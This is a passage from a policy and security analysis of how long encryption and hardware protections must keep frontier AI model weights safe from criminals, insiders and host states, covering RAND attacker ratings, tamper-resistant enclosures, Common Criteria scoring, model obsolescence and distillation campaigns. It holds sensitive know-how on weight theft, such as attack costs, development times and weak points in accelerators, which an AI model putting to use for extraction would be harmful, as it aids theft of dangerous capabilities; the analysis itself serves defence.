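As of late 2026, a developer that wants its weights locked at a Gulf site has to arrange this itself. It can insist in its contract on running its own key server outside the country, on a list of approved machines and on inspections. It can also keep its newest model at home and serve Gulf customers with an older one, which limits what the host could take but gives those customers a weaker product.

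### What the owner can do after a seizure

An owner who learns that a host has seized a data centre still has several means of limiting the damage:

- The key server can refuse all further requests from the site, including requests from machines that pass attestation.
- The owner can remove the site's processors and accelerators from its list of approved machines, so that the host cannot use them to request keys from elsewhere.
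- The chip maker can revoke the certificates of the stolen accelerators, which protects every other model owner whose key server checks for revocation.
- The owner can encrypt its stored files under new keys and delete the old ones, in case the host copied a file but had not yet captured its key.
- The owner can withhold all later models from the site and, if it suspects a class break, from every other site that uses the same chip generation.

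Withholding later models is probably the heaviest penalty, because the host's copy becomes outdated as the owner releases newer models, four a year in the worked example. The penalty is much lighter if the host wanted the stolen model for a particular dangerous ability.

None of these measures can recall weights that the host has already extracted, or protect an encrypted file if the host has already copied it and captured its key. The host can also pass the weights to other states.

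A host state that seizes a data centre also keeps the accelerators, which will run any unencrypted model without the owner's permission. It therefore needs almost no time to set up hardware for the stolen model. Spare parts and firmware updates may stop, but accelerators can work for years without either. Engineers can use the ones that fail in a laboratory to prepare an attack on the next model deployed on the same kind of chip.

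## What security experts estimate attackers can do

A state that studies accelerators in its own laboratory has no reason to publish how long the work took, so outsiders depend on the judgement of security specialists. These specialists have rated attackers, proposed defences and guessed how many years those defences would take to build, but few of their estimates rest on experiments with accelerators.

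### How RAND rated the attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the levels OC1 to OC5, also estimates what attackers at each level can do. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. The experts rated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method, commented on the provisional scores and then debated them at workshops. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

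The table gives the upper limits that define each level and the ratings for three methods.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Defeating protected hardware | Finding a less secure copy | Bribing or persuading an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Up to 20% | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
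| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | 20–40% | Over 80% | 60–80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Protected hardware means tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys, such as smartcards and hardware security modules. The experts thought attackers at OC3 and above were more likely to succeed by bribing someone or finding a neglected copy than by defeating such a device.

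Nevo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained, so a rating of 40 to 60 per cent does not mean that an OC5 attacker has an even chance of getting the model. Each rating also covers only one operation against one target, and a state can try more than once. If OC4 operations were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts on a single chip design are not independent, though, because they all fail if the design has no usable flaw.

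The ratings are based on evidence that the attacks exist, but the percentages are judgements. For protected hardware, Nevo and colleagues cite known methods such as freezing memory to preserve its contents, removing a chip's casing, disturbing its voltage and firing a laser at a transistor. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and each percentage is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and their answers on physical attacks varied widely.

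### Why the ratings give no time to break

These ratings rank attackers but do not show how quickly any of them would succeed, because the experts rated whole operations of different lengths. Converting the ratings to a common period can make a weaker attacker appear faster than a stronger one, which makes no sense. Suppose an OC5 operation lasts three years, has a 50 per cent chance of defeating the hardware and is equally likely to succeed in any month it is still running. Its chance of success within six months is then about 11 per cent. By the same method, an OC4 operation with a 30 per cent chance over one year has a 16 per cent chance within six months.

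RAND's experts gave criminals (OC3) at most a 20 per cent chance against protected hardware, but that rating applies to smartcards, which makers design to resist the person holding them. Server TEEs have no such protection, and in 2025 university researchers extracted keys from server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An owner who applied the smartcard rating to a server would overestimate how secure it is.

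RAND gave several reasons why its ratings might be too low. Many government specialists said that most attacks by well-funded states never become public. States also reuse their tools, so each further theft takes little extra effort. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND (2024) warned that weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. The ratings are therefore best read as minimum estimates when the attacker is the developer's own state.

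### How long stronger defences would take

In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and suggested that the necessary defences might take about five years to develop. RAND gave five years as an example and did not base it on a schedule. According to RAND, experts disagreed about what was needed, with some thinking its recommended measures against criminals and insiders would be enough against every attacker, and others thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an operation by the most capable states (OC5).

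The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to meet RAND's highest security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches RAND's five-year timeline. The task force published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which uses RAND's definition of OC5 for its attacker and so gives no independent estimate of what states can do.

For the accelerator itself, Thiergart and colleagues ask for:

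- a built-in identity, secure storage for keys and the ability to produce attestations
- control over its own memory, so that it can refuse access to the host computer
- encrypted links to other accelerators
- physical tamper protection for the processor cores and memory, where data is readable
- checks that only authorised code runs

Current chips fall short on several of these, including physical attacks, which their makers exclude. Thiergart and colleagues also describe how an attacker can leak the weights by combining several operations, even if the chip checks that each one is permitted. A stronger casing would not fix this. The chip could check the whole sequence, as in the 2024 research design Ascend-CC, or run only a few fixed programs that engineers have checked alone and in combination.

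Chip makers need years to develop such features, so developers have to request them while a chip is still at the design stage. A developer that waits until states start stealing weights will have to use whatever protections its chips already have.

RAND became more optimistic in 2026. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build secure, purpose-built data centres for running trained models now. Hardware that lets data travel in only one direction would separate parts of the system, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. Because the centres would have limited network connections, fixed software and little physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that they can be built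 now still rests on engineering judgement. Physical access is also hard to restrict when the attacker is the state controlling the site.

### A dedicated module for weights

In 2024, RAND recommended developing hardware that would store a model's weights and use them to answer questions without ever releasing them. This would extend the idea of a hardware security module from a few keys to an entire model. The module that Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked eighth in 2026 is a similar proposal. The six projects that scored highest for cost-effectiveness are mostly organisational, such as sharing information about incidents and setting standards for test attacks, and include neither this module nor confidential computing.

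A module that protects model weights would have to do far more than the key-storage security module it is based on, which holds little data and performs short calculations. It would have to contain terabytes of weights and the accelerators that run them, and remove the accelerators' heat without giving attackers a way in.

Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, two of whom hold shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Gekker and colleagues give test attacks, audits, standards and public-private partnerships as examples of recommendations that could increase Irregular's business. The weight module is not among these examples, so the conflict is less direct there. RAND's outside reviewers received the disclosure before judging whether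 the evidence supported the recommendations.

Some of the same experts worked on all three documents, which may matter more than their commercial interests. Vijay Bolina, formerly head of security at Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, contributed to RAND's 2024 report, the SL5 draft and the 2026 agenda. Several people who wrote the agenda had also worked on the RAND report. They are well qualified, but agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

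### Enclosures that react to tampering

Chips that enforce a treaty also need tamper protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor that checks what the accelerator does and placing it inside a secure enclosure.

Security experts consider two kinds of attacker. One wants to avoid being caught, so an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. The other doesn't care who notices, as might be true of a state leaving a treaty. To stop this attacker, the enclosure has to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can extract its keys.

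An enclosure that only records tampering does little to protect model weights, because the owner cannot recall a stolen copy. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), tamper protection used to enforce rules on chip use needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance or, against a state, leave evidence for inspectors. To protect weights, the enclosure needs to destroy the key before an attacker can extract it, even if the attacker does not fear discovery.

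Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including resistance to invasive attacks, but don't specify how much money or time an attacker should need. There is also little test evidence for estimating either figure. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), researchers have not yet tested existing tamper protections extensively on high-performance AI chips. Heat makes these chips particularly hard to protect because an enclosure must let it escape without weakening the barrier.

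Designers also assume different attackers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to make chips stop working without a licence. The main attacker it considers is a secret non-government project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. That budget is 1,000 times the limit RAND set for criminals at OC3. The paper treats a state that openly holds the chips as the harder case, partly because the state may have helped to design or manufacture them.

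The same paper notes that the circuits of advanced accelerators are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely, which makes it harder to rewire a security circuit. This helps less against theft of the weights, because a thief may only need to read the much larger connections between the processor and its memory.

New enclosures would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated protection would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. This includes one to four years for the redesign, which is their own rough guess, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the previous one obsolete for frontier work, which they base on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. Adding an enclosure to existing accelerators would be faster, but the enclosure might be easier for an attacker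 to separate from the chip.

### What a certificate covers

Makers of smaller security devices have long had outside laboratories test their products. In the United States, the main standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3, which has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved encryption and ordinary production-quality components, with no special physical protection.
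- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage, or locks that are hard to pick.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and circuits that erase readable keys when someone opens a cover.
- Level 4 requires a complete protective layer that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once. The device must also protect them when someone pushes its voltage or temperature outside the normal range.

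An enclosure that disables an accelerator before a thief reaches its keys would resemble Level 3 or 4, but the levels specify defences and set no minimum time or cost for defeating them. A Level 3 certificate for a key server's security module is useful to an owner but does not cover the accelerators that receive the key. Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt network traffic between sites. Those devices are much easier to enclose than an accelerator.

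### Scoring an attack on an accelerator

Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products, comes closer to measuring time to break. Evaluators look for working attacks and score each one by the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the product and equipment it requires, with harder attacks scoring higher. A product earns the highest resistance grade only if every working attack scores at least 25.

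An attack that takes up to a day scores 0 points for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. For expertise, a layman scores 0 and a team with several kinds of expert scores 8. For knowledge of the design, public information scores 0 and closely guarded information scores 11. Access scores range from 0 to 10, and equipment scores range from 0 to 9.

Suppose a team buys 50 accelerators and spends 18 months learning to open the package and extract the weight key. It has some restricted design documents and builds its own probes. Once the method works, each extraction takes 40 hours of work. A host state can finish that in two days, but a technician with one undisturbed hour per shift needs ten weeks.

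| Factor | First attack, on purchased chips | Repeat by the host state | Repeat by the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 (18 months) | 1 (two days) | 10 (ten weeks) |
| Expertise | 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 (one expert) | 6 (one expert) |
| Knowledge of the design | 3 (restricted documents) | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 4 (50 chips) | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (over a month beside a guarded server) |
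| Equipment | 7 (custom-built) | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 36 |

The first attack scores far above 25, so the accelerator could still receive the highest grade despite it. A repeat by the host state scores 17, which is 24 points lower. Twenty of those points come from time and expertise, because the state no longer has to develop the method. The technician's attack still scores 36, mostly because the technician has limited access. The inputs are invented, but the totals illustrate the earlier argument that a class break helps a host state much more than an insider.

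The same points can rate demonstrated attacks such as Battering RAM, which uses a $50 device. If someone proficient could repeat it within a day on a server they had bought, it would score 3 for expertise, 1 for access and about 4 for equipment. That total of about 8 is below the 10 needed for the lowest resistance grade.

Evaluators have to judge how long an attack would take and which experts it would need. Laboratories can compare a new smartcard with many earlier ones, but accelerators have no similar record of physical testing.

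Even a correct score may mislead an owner about how long an attack takes. If the team in the example needed only one month to develop its attack, the total would fall from 41 to 26, which is still above 25. That team could therefore break an accelerator with the highest grade in a month, although the models in the worked example need six months of protection. Every attack that takes more than six months scores 19 for time, so the time points do not distinguish a chip that lasts seven months from one that lasts ten years.

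## How quickly frontier models lose their value

A chip that resists attack for seven months is good enough if the model it protects is no longer worth stealing by then. Stolen weights have no public price, so researchers date when another model scores higher, a free model catches up, or the owner retires the model. These events can be months apart for the same model, and which one matters depends on what the thief wants the model for.

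### Time as the top-scoring model

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scored highest each day. GPT-4 led for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

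A model can lose first place without losing much of its value, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost its lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, which scored 150.48 against 150.00. That difference is far smaller than either score's margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.43, appeared 103 days after GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

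The lead among frontier models was still changing in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### How long a free model takes to catch up

A thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. The open-weight lag, the time until a freely downloadable model matches the best closed one, therefore approximates cover time better than the length of a lead does.

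For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and counted the days since the best model in the world was last not significantly better. This lag averaged four months. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the difference as not significant if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That is a lenient test, and the average lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. An earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months, so open-weight models have not been closing the gap on this index.

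The lag is shorter than the cover time an owner needs, because it starts when a better model overtakes the owner's model, not when the owner releases it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its score of 151.41 was above GPT-5 Pro's and below Gemini 3 Pro's. By outright score, the lag on that day was about five months, counted from the last day before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. But GPT-5 Pro was already more than six months old, because OpenAI had released it six weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. As a rough conversion, adding the median lead of seven weeks turns a lag of four months into about five and a half months from release, and a lag of six months into about seven and a half.

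The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would lengthen a four-month lag to nearly eight. Some of that difference may come from hosting. To keep their questions secret, testers may run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service, and a host that runs the model badly lowers its score.

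A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), gives a similar range. It counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag can disappear on a single task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. A thief who wanted a model only for that kind of work would have had no reason to steal Astra.

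A foreign laboratory may care more about the best model in its own country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### How long hacking ability stays ahead

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag separately for cyberattacks. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed like the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

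AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically trained beginner to ones for someone with ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step job that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-protected real ones.

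Both results predate any open-weight rival to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open-weight models would make similar gains. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

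The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

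By October the lag was no shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI used different tests, so the two results do not show whether the lag has grown.

### Replacement and retirement

Owners replace their models quickly. According to the dates in Epoch AI's table of models, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. The earlier worked example assumed a slower pace, with a new model every three months.

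Retirement comes later. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and retired it from ChatGPT in October, after about six months. An owner retires a model when it is no longer worth running because newer models need the same accelerators, but a thief with nothing better may still want it.

Retiring a model also lets its owner delete the decryption key, which protects any encrypted copy that a thief has not yet unlocked. But an owner that drops a model from its chat service may still supply it to business customers, and must then keep the key. The risk therefore ends no earlier than the date the model leaves ChatGPT.

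| Measure | Period that it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time as top model (Epoch AI) | From release until any model scores higher | Median of about seven weeks, up to June 2026 |
| Open-weight lag (Epoch AI) | Since the frontier was last no better than the best open-weight model | Four months, or six on a stricter test, January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight lag (Raschka) | Until an open-weight model reaches an earlier proprietary score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo, December 2026 |
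| Chinese lag (Epoch AI) | Until a Chinese model matches the American frontier | Seven months on average, range four to 14, since 2023 |
| Lag on hacking tasks (AISI) | Between closed and open-weight models with similar results | Four to seven months, mid-2026 |
| Lag on hacking tasks (Barry) | Since the closed frontier stood at the level of the best open-weight model | Six to seven months, October 2026 |
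| Retirement | From release until OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT | About six months |

Each of these periods ends on the date a model loses one kind of value, which may matter to some thieves but not others. Unlike the four months in the earlier examples, these periods are not half-lives.

### What the thief wants the model for

A rival company wants a head start, so a stolen model is worth only as much as its lead over the company's own best model. Chinese laboratories are seven months behind the frontier on average. A laboratory that far behind would gain seven months by stealing a model on release day, but only two by stealing it five months later. A rival at the frontier would gain only weeks.

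A state that wants to automate research also gains most from an early theft. Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed of a national laboratory's work until the laboratory has an equally good model of its own, seven months after the release. Stealing the model on release day yields seven extra months of research, and stealing it four months later yields three. Discoveries from the first months also speed up later work, which adds to the advantage of stealing early. A lock that delays such a state by four months therefore removes more than half of the benefit.

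Criminals and military hackers need a model that can defeat their targets' defences, even if it is not the best one. They stop gaining from a stolen model once an equally capable one is free to download or defenders have caught up.

Defenders with early access to a strong model can use it to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic let partners in Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before the public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that Mythos or similar models found many of them.

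A published repair can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs into working attacks before the repaired version reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model that can attack each new batch of repairs stays useful, even though any single flaw loses its value once users have the update.

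Some defenders also adapt more slowly than others, so a model that has become useless against a large bank may keep working against hospitals for years. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

Help with biological weapons probably loses value more slowly, because software updates cannot protect people from a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Someone who steals the weights can remove such safeguards by further training. A stolen model stays useful for this purpose until an equally capable one is freely available. After that,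 protecting the weights no longer helps, although the danger to the public remains.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A small group without data-centre accelerators can struggle to run a stolen frontier model, so it may be better off waiting up to a year for a smaller free one.

### Restricted and unreleased models

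The measures above cover only models public enough for outsiders to score. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the real gap between closed and free models may be larger. For instance, its table of models lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

Measuring a model's useful life from its release can also leave out months when the model already existed. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The weights may have changed in between, but a thief who took them in December would have had something close to o3 almost four months before the public did. If a developer uses a model internally for four months and a free competitor takes six months after release to match it, the weights need protection for ten months.

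Some models are available only to selected customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports, and in testing the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. A restricted model is worth more to a thief than a public one, because the thief cannot get the same ability by opening an account. It also keeps its value longer, because competitors cannot question it at length and imitate its answers.

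Restricting access to a model also makes the lock safer. A model for a few dozen customers needs fewer accelerators than a popular chat service, so its key is in fewer places, and the owner can keep the model out of countries whose governments they do not trust.

Restricting a model does not stop competitors from developing the same ability independently. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI reported a large jump in hacking ability for both. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so its owner could monitor and ban users. A closed competitor reduces the restricted model's commercial value much more than its value to a thief who wants to avoid such controls.

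### Do high running costs make theft less attractive?

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the balance between the two affects how much stolen weights are worth. A thief gets the improvements from training for free, but has to pay for the longer computation on every question.

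Ord's example assumes that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing spent on each answer grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimated that this cost falls about fourfold a year, halving every six months. If the thief used the model as widely as its owner does, running it would cost far more than training it did.

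He said his argument depends on developers using the extra computation after release. They can also use it during training, by letting a model reason at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly. A thief who stole the new model's weights would get the results of that reasoning without repeating the computation.

Later evidence contradicts the assumption that training would stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train, and that GPT-5 took about three times and xAI's Grok 4 about 24 times as many as GPT-4, though it calls the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative. Bengio and colleagues find that more computing power in initial training still improves models. They also report particularly large gains on complex reasoning from longer computation, so Ord was right that this method is important.

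How much running costs matter depends on how many answers the thief needs. Ord's appendix approximates the computing for training as N × D and for use as d × N × I, where

- N is the number of weights, about 10^12 for a GPT-4-level model,
- D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, about 10^13,
- d is the number of questions, and
- I is the number of tokens per answer, about 1,000.

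Running the model therefore takes more computation than training it only when d × I exceeds D, which requires 10 billion questions. A thief who wanted a million answers of 100,000 tokens each would generate 10^11 tokens and need about 1 per cent of the original training computation.

Current prices also suggest that a hacker could afford to run a stolen model. AISI paid roughly $85 for each 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a human expert cost $100 an hour, 20 hours of the same work would cost $2,000. A state that wanted 10,000 automated researchers, each using 100 million tokens a day, would pay about $310 million a year at AISI's price. That is nearly a third of the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for a top-priority state operation, so running costs could limit such a plan. However, a thief would pay for hardware and electricity instead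 of the developer's price, and a host state that had seized the data centre would already have the hardware.

Ord's argument works better once a free model has caught up. AISI put the cost of the same attempt at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so real costs may differ. A thief who still had the Opus 4.5 weights by then could save money by downloading V4-Pro and using it instead.

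### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A competitor can acquire a model's abilities without breaking any encryption by asking the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies conclude that distillation significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the extracted data.

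The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later versions of V3. The discrepancy makes the agencies' account of which data went into which model less reliable, but it does not disprove the accusation.

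The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the allegation is true, a competitor benefited from Fable 5 within 37 days of its release, and encrypting the model's weights could not have prevented that.

On 10 September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day. That averages up to about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, far more than a person would type.

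Even at this scale, distillation is cheap compared with attacking a chip. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $10 per million tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $3 million. The agencies say Chinese companies paid less by sharing bulk subscriptions among developers. RAND puts the budget of a state operation below top priority at up to $10 million, and such an operation may fail.

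The accusations come from one side of a commercial and political contest. The Straits Times article, a Reuters report, contains no reply from Alibaba, the other companies or the Chinese government. Anthropic identified the operators from its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

A competitor's distilled copy may lack abilities that the original's answers don't show. The Decoder suggests this as a reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so few such answers would have ended up in the training data. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' filters for their tests, so they measured abilities that ordinary users can't access. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills. If The Decoder is right, a rival company can get much of what it wants through distillation, but a hacker still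 has a reason to steal the weights.

AI companies can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists measures the agencies recommend, such as checking identities, watching for accounts that are active around the clock and sending suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. Companies can also add noise to answers, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. If these measures work, competitors that depend on distillation will take longer to catch up, so the encrypted weights will stay valuable for longer and the lock will have to hold for longer.

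## Criminals, insiders and states set against model lifetimes

Whether a lock holds long enough depends on who attacks it and what they want the model for. Three cover times represent the main uses of a stolen model:

- Six months for a commercial lead. Free models match a closed one roughly five and a half to seven and a half months after its release.
- Twelve months for a lead in AI research. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by seven months on average, and a developer may use a model internally for about four months before releasing it.
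- Thirty-six months for a dangerous capability, such as help with weapons. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long such a capability keeps its value to a thief.

### What each attacker needs

If a server's main processor handles the weight key, anyone who can reach an approved server can copy the published attacks on Intel and AMD processors. The first row of the table shows what researchers achieved on their own servers. The other rows assume a stricter design, in which only the accelerator receives the key and the key server accepts only listed machines. An attacker would then need a method that works on the accelerator. Nobody has published one, so those rows contain no demonstrated cost or development time.

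"Demonstrated" means the event happened and is on public record. "Inferred" figures come from other hardware or from the limits RAND set for each level of attacker, and "assumed" figures are guesses.

| Attacker | Cost | Development time | Time per chip | Chance of detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers attacking their own main processor | Under $1,000 of equipment (demonstrated) | Not published | 3 to 45 minutes (demonstrated) | None | High |
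| Criminal group | $1 million to $10 million (inferred) | 13 months to 12 years (inferred) | 6 hours to 10 weeks (assumed) | High (assumed) | Low |
| Insider acting alone | Under $10,000, using a published method (assumed) | 1 to 5 years' wait for publication (inferred) | One shift to 10 weeks (assumed) | Moderate (assumed); two other insider cases took 2 days and 19 months to surface (demonstrated) | Low |
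| Insider working for a state | $10 million to $1 billion (inferred) | 6 to 24 months (assumed) | One shift to 10 weeks (assumed) | Moderate (assumed) | Low |
| Foreign state without site access | $10 million to $1 billion (inferred) | 6 to 24 months (assumed) | Hours to days, once it has a way in (assumed) | Moderate (assumed) | Very low |
| Host state without a leading chip industry | $10 million to $1 billion (inferred) | 12 to 48 months (assumed) | An hour to a week (assumed) | Very low (assumed) | Low |
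| Host state with a leading chip industry | $10 million to $1 billion (inferred) | 6 to 24 months, or none if its own firms designed the chip (assumed) | An hour to a week (assumed) | Very low (assumed) | Low |

The criminal group's development time is the range for the three consoles whose breaks most resemble key theft, from the Switch to the Xbox One. Its cost is based on *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which estimates that physically reverse engineering a chip with 28-nanometre circuits takes three to six months and $500,000 to $2 million of equipment. Renting a laboratory for the same period at $5,000 to $10,000 a day would cost about as much. Accelerators have much finer circuits, so the table allows for a higher cost.

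An insider without a laboratory has to wait until someone publishes a method. One such method, TEE.fail, appeared a year after AMD launched the newest processors it affects. The wait may be longer for other chips. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) notes that recent published attacks on smartphone processors used devices more than five years old. Researchers may have used old phones because they already had them, so five years is only a rough guide to how long newer phones would resist attack.

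For states, the table uses half and double the earlier placeholders for the time to break the lock, which were 12 months for a country with a leading chip industry and 24 months for one without. Technical trends don't narrow the range because they push in opposite directions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that the electron microscopes used to study chips are getting cheaper, but that the growing number of metal layers makes it harder to find a particular circuit.

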